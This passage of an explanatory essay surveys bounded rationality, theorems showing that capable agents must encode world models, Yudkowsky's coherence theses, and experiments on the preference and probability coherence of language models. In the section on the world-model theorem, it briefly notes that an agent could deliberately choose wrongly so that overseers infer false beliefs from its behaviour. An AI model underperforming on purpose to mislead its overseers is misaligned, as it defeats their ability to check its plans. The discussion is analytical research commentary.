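The sequence makes intuitive sense given limited computing resources. A very small machine would waste its resources on planning because it would have to act almost as soon as it began. A larger one has the resources to plan, and a still larger one can consider enough plans to benefit from choosing between them. The sequence is more informative than a forecast that capable agents will be "more rational" because it describes which abilities a well-designed agent should gain and in roughly what order.

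This progression is best understood as a tendency, however. A chess program can deliberate without episodic memory, examining millions of positions while remembering no earlier games. The right architecture depends on the task as well as on the machine. Since full rationality is uncomputable, a general agent can never reach the last stage, no matter how many resources it gains.

### When even approximation is intractable

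A bounded agent cannot always get roughly the right answer for much less work. Cognitive scientists often say that the brain approximates Bayesian inference because exact inference is intractable. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that, without restrictions on the problem, approximating Bayesian inference is intractable too.

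A puzzle about switches shows how this can happen. Fair coin tosses set each of 140 switches to on or off, and another toss makes a lamp green or red. A formula describes certain combinations of switches. You then learn that either the lamp is green and the switches satisfy the formula, or the lamp is red and every switch is on. How confident should you be that the lamp is green?

If s combinations satisfy the formula, the lamp is green in s of s + 1 equally likely cases and red in the other, so the probability of green is s/(s + 1). This is 0 if no combination satisfies the formula and at least 1/2 if any does. An estimate within 0.2 of the right answer is therefore enough to determine whether the formula can be satisfied. A method that always gave estimates this accurate quickly would solve the same kind of problem as checking 140 beliefs for consistency, for which nobody has found a method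 that is fast in every case.

Sampling doesn't avoid the difficulty. In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum argued that people may do well to base decisions on very few imagined possibilities, drawn in proportion to their probability. Suppose one of two answers has a 70% chance of being right. Someone who calculates this will be right 70% of the time, someone who follows a single sample 58%, and someone who follows the majority of five samples 63%. If samples take effort, one may be enough. But in the puzzle about switches, if the formula can be satisfied, at least half of the samples will have a green lamp, and each of those contains a combination that satisfies it. Drawing a few samples is therefore as hard as solving the original problem.

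Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij recommended that theorists who use Bayesian models identify restrictions that make inference tractable and then check whether the problems people face satisfy them. For example, if the switches stood in a row and each depended only on the one before, a program could calculate the exact probability for the last switch with fewer than 600 multiplications. Many real problems may have this kind of structure. Results about the hardest cases may also reveal little about ordinary ones, and programs solve many large formulas quickly. But anyone who relies on this has to show that the agent will mostly meet ordinary cases, which is difficult for a general agent.

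A defender of resource-rational analysis can reply that a bounded agent only has to use its resources as well as any available program could, however far its answer is from the ideal one. This avoids the objection but weakens the link between the ideal and the agent's behaviour. On a hard version of the puzzle, the best program for a given machine might assign a high credence to the lamp being red when the ideal credence in green is almost 1.

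## What good performance alone implies about an agent

The theories discussed so far start from an ideal, or from the best program for a machine, and measure how far an agent falls short of it. Another approach starts from an agent's performance and tries to prove what any agent that performs that well must be like inside. If this works, a forecaster could learn something about a future agent from its success alone, without assuming that it is coherent.

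### Selection theorems

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) gave this approach its name. It proposed that researchers first specify what a process such as natural selection, machine learning or market competition selects for, and in which environments, and then prove what structure the surviving agents will have.

Wentworth uses "structure" to mean what kind of thing an agent's goals and beliefs are, and how they connect to each other and to the world. Theorists usually represent goals with a utility function over the outcomes of bets, states of the world or whole histories, but human goals often concern things that people can only infer, such as whether a friend is happy.

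The best structure for an agent depends on its environment. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the example of Pac-Man, where a picture of the screen contains everything a player needs to know. An agent that stores the state of the world as a grid of pixels can therefore do well at the game, though the same format would be useless for many other tasks.

Theorems about dominated strategies are an early, incomplete example of results on what good performance implies about an agent. As *Selection Theorems* acknowledges, they show only that some other strategy would do better. The reader has to assume that the selection process will favour that strategy, and this assumption fails when an agent could be exploited but never is.

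In a review on the forum LessWrong, the user DragonGod defended the programme by comparing it to a result about sorting. Ten items can be in 3,628,800 different orders, and no comparison between two items is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders that remain possible. Since 21 halvings are not enough to leave only one order, any program that sorts ten items by comparing them will sometimes need at least 22 comparisons, whatever computer it runs on. DragonGod hoped for equally general results about the safety of AI systems.

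The same review warned that such theorems are useful only if their assumptions fit the systems that matter. A language model trained only to predict text, for example, is powerful but may not be an agent in the usual sense. Similarly, Wentworth said in the discussion that theorists can't choose a system's structure for their own convenience. If a system predicts that a parcel will come on either Monday or Friday, reporting Wednesday as its best estimate would be misleading.

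### Reading a probability from a choice

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned a model of its environment. A world model here is a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

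The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these simple goals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For example, "Clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3.

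The agent is a rule that gives an action for every history and every goal. It has a failure rate of δ at depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it).

If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. This definition of failure rate does not require the agent to obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms or Savage's.

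The theorem applies to agents that never choose at random. If such an agent has a failure rate δ below 1 at some depth n greater than 1, anyone who can see how it responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

To see how the proof works, imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on 20% of pushes. The robot is given a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in its next ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open more than k times. Its first button press commits it to one of these. The robot can always return to the closed door for another push, so its success depends only on how often the door opens.

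| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | blue |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | blue |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | red |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | red |

The best agent switches from blue to red when k reaches 2. Dividing 2 by the ten pushes gives 0.2, so an observer who has never seen the door can infer the door's probability of opening from the robot's choices. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

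A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same point. If it pressed red when k is 1, it would succeed at most 38% of the time, but it must succeed at least 0.9 × 62%, or 56%, of the time. A robot with a failure rate of 0.9 could switch anywhere from 0 to 4, so the observer's estimate could be anything from 0 to 0.4. The general bound comes from calculating how far the switching point can be from the average number of openings without exceeding the allowed failure rate.

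### Short-sighted and far-sighted agents

Each push adds two steps to the goal, and pressing the button adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. For a door that opens 20% of the time, the theorem gives these limits on the error:

| Pushes | Depth of goal | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.42 | no useful limit |
| 10 | 21 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
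| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Greater depth can make up for failures. For example, the theorem guarantees as much about a robot that meets the weaker standard over 1,000 pushes as about one that meets the stronger standard over 100 pushes.

For goals of depth 1, the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better, because an agent that cares only about the next state can be optimal without knowing any transition probability. If such an agent pushes a door rather than pulling it, an observer can infer that pushing is at least as likely to open it. But the two actions might be equally likely to work, with any probability from 0 to 1.

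Even a far-sighted agent may know little about rare events. Suppose one push in a thousand brings the door off its hinges. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 over 100 pushes, the limit on the error in the estimated probability is 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself. The agent could treat the accident as impossible and still meet the standard. The theorem guarantees an estimate within 10% of the true probability only when the goals have a depth of about 222,000 or more. An evaluator therefore can't infer from an agent's success at ordinary tasks that it knows about rare disasters.

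Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For the agents with the most training, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.031 with goals up to depth 200, and deeper goals brought no further improvement.

The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 steps, an agent would have tried each combination of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the method still worked. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's behaviour. It doesn't test whether an agent built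 without a model will develop one, because these agents planned with an explicit model from the start.

### What an agent must know about causes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already proved a related theorem about changes in the environment rather than changes of goal. It showed that an agent that can keep making good decisions under a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model, which describes what affects what. A sailor can predict storms from a falling barometer without knowing why the two go together. But if someone might tamper with the barometer, the sailor also needs to know that moving its needle doesn't cause a storm.

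Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose two lamps always change together. An agent that knows the probability of each next state can plan for any goal that involves the lamps without knowing which lamp controls the other. But it would need to know this if someone might disconnect one of them.

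An agent can also know what each action is likely to do without knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves this in general. For example, two doors might each open on half of pushes and half of pulls. On each attempt, a hidden mechanism lets the first door open by exactly one of the two methods, and the second by both or neither. After a failed push, pulling instead would have opened the first door but not the second. The transition probabilities are the same for both doors, so an agent could achieve every goal as well as possible without knowing which door it faced.

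### Whether the agent uses the model

A robot could pass the test with the buttons by looking up its answers in a table, such as "blue, blue, red, red". The point where the answers switch from blue to red encodes the number 0.2, but the robot never calculates with that number and couldn't apply it to a new problem. Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they explicitly don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan.

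This is a weak sense of having a model, though some researchers already use the term loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term covers learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. The theorem is more useful as a claim about information. Whatever process produced the robot's table, information about how often the door opens must have got into it.

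The theorem's assumption is very close to its conclusion. Choosing between "at most two openings" and "more than two" is almost the same as answering a question about the door's probability, so an agent that chooses well for every k obviously has the answer. This makes the result less surprising, but competence is easier to observe than knowledge, and the theorem gives an exact relation between them. The assumption is a more serious limitation when a system is good at other kinds of task. The proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition, but the agent must be competent at those goals or at others that are equally revealing. Nayebi likewise concludes that an agent needs to represent only the distinctions that its tasks test.

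The result avoids a fault in the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Many people take that theorem to show that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, and a deterministic policy might take the same action in every state. The robot's choices are more informative, because if the door opened on half of pushes, the best agent would switch at 5 instead of 2.

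A different limitation of Savage's theorem is that it can assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that has learned nothing, whereas the probabilities recovered from a competent agent must be close to the true ones. Richens and colleagues also describe how the same procedure can recover the model of an agent with false beliefs, if the agent chooses well by the standards of that model. An observer could use this to learn an agent's beliefs without assuming that the agent satisfies Savage's axioms.

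An observer can't use any of these procedures to learn what an agent wants, because the observer supplies the goal each time and sees what the agent does to achieve it. The coherence argument doesn't show that an agent with consistent preferences will pursue goals in the world, and the theorem can't show this either.

### Agents that toss coins

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, but only if their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent could otherwise meet the condition by guessing. A robot that knows nothing about the door can toss a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons, and it will succeed half the time for every k. Even the best agent succeeds at most 100% of the time, so the robot's failure rate on these goals is never above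 one half.

This weakens one of Richens and colleagues' claims, that an agent must have a highly accurate model if it can achieve very deep goals, even with a high failure rate. That is true only of agents that never randomise. The limits in the last column of the table depend on this restriction, since they concern an agent that may do much worse than the coin-tosser on any one goal but can't randomise.

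The guarantee still holds for failure rates below one half, but it is weaker. For a failure rate of 0.1 and 100 pushes, Cifuentes's limit on the error is 0.07, compared with 0.04 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The robot need only choose between the door opening a given number of times in a row and staying shut a given number of times in a row. If each push has a 20% chance of opening the door, it stays shut for seven pushes 21% of the time and for eight pushes 17% of the time. The best agent would therefore bet on seven failures over one opening, but on one opening over eight failures. These two choices show that the probability of opening is between 0.188 and 0.204. As the number of pushes grows from 100 to 10,000, the error bound for these goals shrinks about fiftyfold, compared with tenfold in the original theorem.

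### Agents that can't see everything

The original theorem assumes that the agent always knows what state it is in, and Richens and colleagues left open what happens when it doesn't. Cifuentes proves that the result still holds, even for a robot that sees nothing. This is possible because the goals refer to the true state of the world and have no time limit. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually push the door ten times, and it can achieve its goal without ever finding out. It only has to choose the right button, which requires knowing the door's probability of opening. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the goals had a time limit, and that a blind agent would not need to know the world if its goals concerned only what it observes.

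Nayebi's approach seems closer to the situation of real agents because it tests them with bets about future observations, and it also leads to a result about memory. Suppose a robot faces a closed door, and half the time it heard someone bolt the door earlier. A push opens the door 90% of the time if it is unbolted and 10% of the time if it is bolted. A robot that remembers what it heard can win 90% of its bets on whether the door will open. A robot that has forgotten must bet the same way in both cases, so it wins only half its bets, which is 44% below the best possible result. Any robot with a smaller shortfall on these bets must have a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

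Bets at even odds show only whether the agent thinks an event is more likely than not. An agent that gives the door a 60% chance of opening will bet the same way as one that gives it 90%. Nayebi recovers the actual figure by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. If the agent always bets correctly, ten lotteries with chances of winning evenly spaced from 5% to 95% are enough to determine each probability to within 5 percentage points.

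Nayebi derives further results from particular mixtures of tasks. For example, if the right bet depends on which of several conditions holds, an agent that does well must keep track of the condition. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember only what the tests require, there is an exact translation between their memories. A forecaster might therefore expect some similarities between agents with very different designs, but only where their tasks are similar.

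### Average performance and real tasks

A real agent may be excellent at most goals but always fail at a few. Its worst failure rate is then 1, so the original theorem implies nothing about it. Nayebi replaces the worst case with regret averaged over all the test goals, where regret is the proportion by which an agent falls short of the best possible chance of success. The average error in the recovered model is then at most the average regret plus terms that shrink as the goals get deeper. Greater depth no longer makes up for failures, because with an average regret of 0.1, this upper limit never falls below 0.1, however far ahead the agent plans.

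An agent can also have low average regret while knowing nothing about what its actions do. In a world with 1,000 states where each action has one certain result, 999 of the possible next states never follow a given action. An agent that always bets that a transition will be rare is wrong about only one in a thousand, so its average regret is about 0.001. In a large world, low average regret is therefore informative only if the tests concentrate on outcomes that are in real doubt. Nayebi's main results for agents with limited observations require something like this, by ruling out tests where one answer is nearly always correct.

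*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond. Developers can use such a model as a separate simulator or combine it with the agent. The theorem only partly supports this project, because it implies that a sufficiently capable agent already encodes this information, but not that a separate simulator is the best way to provide it.

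It is also doubtful whether language agents meet the theorem's conditions. An agent that works on a computer sees only part of the system it is changing. The test goals also require the agent to return to earlier states and try again, which it can't do if it deletes the only copy of a file. Richens and colleagues expect agents to need even more knowledge in realistic environments, but their proof doesn't cover such environments.

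Richens and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid the difficulty of modelling the world by training agents without an explicit model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had hoped they could when he proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues also suggest that overseers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. This depends on the agent doing its best at whatever goals the overseer gives it, since an agent that deliberately pressed the wrong button would lead the overseer to infer a wrong probability.

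Both lessons also leave out the computation an agent needs. In the theorem, an agent is a complete set of responses to every history and goal, with no limit on the time or memory needed to produce them. Even a small world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and with ten actions it has about 11 trillion transition probabilities. An agent that could achieve deep goals involving all of these probabilities would have to encode them all in some form. A designer with an ordinary computer has to find a compact way to do this or decide which probabilities the agent can do without, and the theorem doesn't show how to do either.

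## Whether optimisation removes the incoherence that observers can predict

An agent can be good at all its tasks and still hold contradictory beliefs, as long as no task exposes the contradiction. Yudkowsky, who accepts that full coherence would take any real agent too much computation, illustrates this on Arbital with a theorem and a lemma.

To put numbers to the example, suppose A is a theorem that an agent hasn't proved. When someone asks about A alone, the agent sees no promising way to prove it and gives it a credence of 0.2. Later, someone asks how likely it is that A and B are both true, where B is a helpful lemma. The agent thinks B has a 0.8 chance of being true and A has a 0.9 chance if B is true, so it answers 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. But A is true whenever A and B are both true, so the probability axioms don't allow "A and B" to be more probable than A.

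The agent never holds these two credences at the same time. Once it has thought about B, it would also give A a credence of at least 0.72. But it received no outside evidence between the two answers, and the change can cost it money. Suppose it sells a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if A is true, and later buys a ticket for 72 cents that pays $1 if A and B are both true. It is now 52 cents worse off. If both statements are true, the payouts cancel out, and if A is false, neither ticket pays. If A is true and B is false, the agent loses another dollar.

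A better mathematician would think of this lemma before answering the question about A. But there are always harder theorems, and no agent can search for every useful lemma before it answers.

### Two weaker theses

Yudkowsky suggests two claims that might hold despite this concession. The first, which we can call the bounded-rules thesis, is that advanced agents will strictly obey some bounded form of rationality that includes a theory of logical uncertainty. Any departures from its rules would be ones that people lack the computing power to understand. Such rules would presumably let an agent change its mind about A when it thinks of B.

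Yudkowsky finds it quite plausible that optimisation removes the incoherence that observers can predict, but admits that this thesis has a large gap because the rules it needs are missing. Logical induction could fill part of the gap, but nobody can use it to test the answers an agent gives today.

The other claim, the unpredictability thesis, is that people will not be able to predict any large violation of coherence by an advanced agent. If a human can work out with little effort that an agent will make a certain mistake, an advanced agent should be able to work it out too. If the mistake is large enough for people to care about, it should also harm the agent enough to be worth preventing. Yudkowsky thinks any practical conclusions should be based on this thesis.

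In the example, an observer who already knew the lemma could have predicted the jump from 0.2 to 0.72. The unpredictability thesis implies that people will not know useful lemmas that an advanced agent overlooks. The agent can still make many mistakes under this thesis, as long as nobody knows beforehand where they will be. To refute the thesis, someone would have to name two questions and say how the agent's answers will conflict before asking them. Asking ten thousand questions and then picking out two conflicting answers would not be enough.

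Taken literally, the thesis is false, because anyone can predict that an agent will be wrong about R, the program that does the opposite of what the agent expects. But people are unlikely to encounter R outside a proof, and an agent could refuse to bet on it. The thesis is more interesting as a claim about mistakes that an agent could avoid with reasonable effort.

### How predictable violations could survive

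Some violations may be harmless. Suppose a program has circular preferences among three typefaces but only ever has to choose one for each report. Its users could easily predict its inconsistent choices, but it would gain nothing by becoming consistent. The preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album is another predictable violation that needn't leave the agent worse off. Arbital accepts that advanced agents might keep harmless violations, since removing them would not be worth even a little computation.

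A violation may stop being harmless when people learn about it. If someone began charging the program a cent to switch typefaces, the program could save money by settling on one. Predictable violations are therefore most likely to last where nobody can profit from them.

Some methods of building powerful systems might also leave incoherence in place. Yudkowsky imagines designers who run fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware and prevent the resulting system from rewriting itself or building other agents. Training might even reward incoherence. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model that properly captures incoherent training data should end up with incoherent beliefs. A model that learns to predict what people write would predict less accurately if it removed the contradictions from their opinions. But if the model could reason about its own answers and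 change itself, it might remove the contradictions anyway.

There may also be a better theory than expected utility, and Yudkowsky thinks humans have not been around long enough to rule this out. But he argues that this possibility alone wouldn't let anyone predict a particular violation of expected utility. They would have to know the better theory, and it would have to recommend something that looks like the circular taxi rides. He still warns developers against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out not to be coherent.

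The argument also depends on its final step, that people should treat an agent as coherent if nobody can predict its violations. Yudkowsky knows of no relevant case where this fails, but random errors could be one. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one decision out of ten, at random. Nobody can predict which decision it will get wrong next, but anyone who treated the agent as coherent would mispredict a tenth of its decisions.

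The step could also fail for an agent with many separate values. DragonGod's forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that people, animals and trained neural networks act on values that different situations bring out, and that neither evolution nor training replaces these with one fixed utility function. A commenter replied that such agents will tend to resolve the conflicts they notice among their values, but won't want to maximise a single utility function everywhere, because changing themselves that way would go against their existing preferences. Such an agent might never do anything as visibly wasteful as the taxi rides, yet no single utility function would predict its behaviour well. Another commenter objected that such agents could still build other systems that do maximise utility.

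### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Experiments on language models can show which violations become rarer as models improve, though they can't settle how agents far more advanced than these will behave. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

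They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the language model would be expected to choose the first 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this pattern more closely. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three random outcomes would be circular was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that chose randomly within each pair. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

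*Utility Engineering* measures transitivity and how well a utility function fits a model's choices. Its results are some evidence for the unpredictability thesis, since an observer could easily notice violations such as circular preferences. They provide little evidence about the bounded-rules thesis because the paper compares the models' choices with full coherence. The models also had to choose one of the two options, so the experiment would record a preferential gap as indifference or a weak preference.

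Averaging over the two orders can hide another kind of inconsistency. Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a kayak 90% of the time when the parrot comes first, but only 30% of the time when it comes second. The average is a mild 60% preference for the parrot, even though the order affects the model's choices more than the prizes do. An observer who always predicted the first option would be right 80% of the time.

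Other researchers have found similar effects. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found very few circular preferences, but all but one of the open-weight (publicly downloadable) models they tested tended to favour the first option. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that tiny changes in a user's wording can swing a model between opposing views, but also that advanced models share a concentrated core of values. Both can be true because an average over many questions may be stable even if the individual answers are not. The average describes a model's general tendencies, but someone exploiting the model only needs to find a wording that changes its answer.

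### Choices with consequences

In *Utility Engineering*, models did not receive the options they chose, such as the parrot. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead gave 20 models choices between tasks and required them to start the one they chose. The tasks included answering questions from the website Quora and doing the work of professionals such as engineers and estate agents. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026.

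When models chose between questions, the more capable ones had circular preferences less often (a correlation of −0.67). Some of this correlation arose because weaker models tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position. When Wang and colleagues left out the models that did this most, the correlation for questions was still −0.60. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

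Wang and colleagues reply that circular preferences are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from a model's values. This is reasonable for measuring transitivity, but a model that no longer always chooses "A" has not necessarily acquired more stable values. The results support the unpredictability thesis in one respect, because position bias is very easy to predict and the most capable models seem to have less of it.

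A consistent ranking may also have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use these preferences to improve the models' performance on tasks, but found no reliable effect. Consistency in choosing between descriptions is therefore only weak evidence for either of Yudkowsky's theses, since both concern agents whose beliefs and preferences guide their actions.

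### Preferences under small changes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences remain consistent when outcomes change in small steps. They turned outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into 100 ladders of seven steps, each step having more of some desirable property than the last. For example, a ladder about wildlife might run from a slight local improvement to the recovery of a species. They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each.

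A coherent model should choose a higher step over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a lower one. For each ladder and statement, a model passed only if its preference for the ladder never fell as the steps rose. The average pass rate for 16 versions of models was 59.5%, and the highest, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning, was 80.1%. Larger size didn't consistently help, as the three sizes of GPT-5.4 show:

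| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning helped all three models but lowered the pass rate of another, GLM-4.5, from 80% to 71%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims about coherent values were overstated.

However, the difference from *Utility Engineering* is smaller than it looks. A single fall in six steps is enough to fail this test. If falls were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about 8% of steps were falls. A model also passes if it doesn't respond to the steps at all, because its preference never falls. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose preferences changed little from step to step. With reasoning, it showed a statistically clear upward trend in only 58% of comparisons.

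*Incoherent Values?* measures whether models' preferences stay in order when the researchers vary an outcome. Its results bear on the unpredictability thesis because the failures followed a pattern. Among the models with reasoning, the average pass rate was 89% for ladders about life and species, but 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. An observer could therefore predict which subjects would produce more failures, but not which step would fail. The models could usually identify the right order, choosing the higher of two steps on the same ladder 97% of the time when both were shown side by side. As with the theorem and the lemma, the inconsistency appeared only between answers that the model gave separately.

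Random noise doesn't seem to explain all these inconsistencies. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices come from fixed utilities plus the same kind of noise for every outcome, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this rule and rejected it in nearly all cases.

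The Thurstonian model can accommodate this because it allows some utilities to be noisier than others. If C's utility is much noisier than the rest, A could beat B 99% of the time and B could beat C 62% of the time, while A beats C only 74% of the time. But this still suggests that the inconsistencies have a structure, and that an observer who learned it could predict some of them.

### Whether failures become more random

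A model can also be inconsistent by getting different results when it repeats the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models each task at least 30 times and divided their average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias comes from mistakes that the model makes consistently, and variance comes from differences between its attempts. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". One way to calculate it uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the right answer over all the options. For a question with four options, three imaginary models would score as follows:

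| Model's behaviour | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Picks at random from all four | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Is right 90% of the time, and otherwise always picks the same wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones.

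Harder tasks usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their errors were more inconsistent. But instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random than those of smaller models on easy questions, but at least as random on the hardest questions.

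Averaging several attempts reduces the variance without changing the bias. If bias² is 0.2 and variance is 0.6, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging 16 attempts would cut the variance to 0.0375 and error-incoherence to 16%. But an agent often can't undo an action in the real world and try again.

Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure provides only limited support for this. The last model in the table fails in the same way every time it fails, yet has an error-incoherence of 90%. Similarly, a system that pursued the same harmful goal in a tenth of its attempts would look highly incoherent. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers train a system towards the wrong objective, consistent errors could come to dominate as the system improves. They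 believe their own tasks did not meaningfully involve this problem.

Error-incoherence has little to do with the coherence that Yudkowsky discusses. A traveller who paid for the same three taxi rides every day would have an error-incoherence of zero. The results don't test the bounded-rules thesis. They are compatible with the unpredictability thesis, because nobody can predict a particular random error, but they count against treating an agent as coherent merely because nobody can predict its mistakes.

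### Whether stated probabilities obey the axioms

The most direct way to test whether a model's beliefs are coherent is to ask it for several related probabilities and check whether they are consistent. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) combined models' answers into sums that would equal zero if the answers were coherent, and found systematic deviations like those in human judgements. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this result with GPT-4.

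More recent models mostly avoid one of the best-known human mistakes, the conjunction fallacy, which is to judge two things together more probable than one of them alone. *OptimismBench* (2026) found no violations in Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3, and rates of 5% in Haiku 4.5 and 10% in Mistral Large. But on a less familiar test, in which more of a cause should make its effect more likely, all five models got the order wrong in 28% to 33% of comparisons. For example, a model might give a student who studies for six hours a lower chance of passing than one who studies for four.

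The dose test assumes that more of the cause makes the effect more likely, which the probability axioms alone don't require. The contrast is still relevant to the unpredictability thesis, because training seems to have removed a violation that many people know about and left another that researchers could find by looking for it.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether models' probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, and asked in separate requests whether each label was right and whether it was not. The models were Jev, which answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with its reasoning switched off.

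Jev's answers missed the required total by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as variation between repeated answers to the same questions would explain. Qwen's missed by 0.293 on average when Li and colleagues used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word, and by 0.122 when it wrote out a probability. By the next-word measure, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Because the two measures give different results, it is unclear which number to treat as Qwen's credence, and *Are language models rational?* doubts that language models have credences in the sense that the axioms require.

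Jev's errors were also predictable. Exactly one of the three labels is right, but Jev's probabilities for them added up to 1.14 on average, which would expose it to a Dutch book. Users could easily correct this by asking about all three labels and dividing each answer by the total. The unpredictability thesis rules out such violations in advanced agents. But Jev may not be an advanced agent, since Li and colleagues also cite a comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for statements and their negations added up to almost exactly 1.

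### Reasoning through an unknown

A harder test comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who used the law of total probability. In one of his examples, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. From the evidence given, it has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must therefore be

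0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

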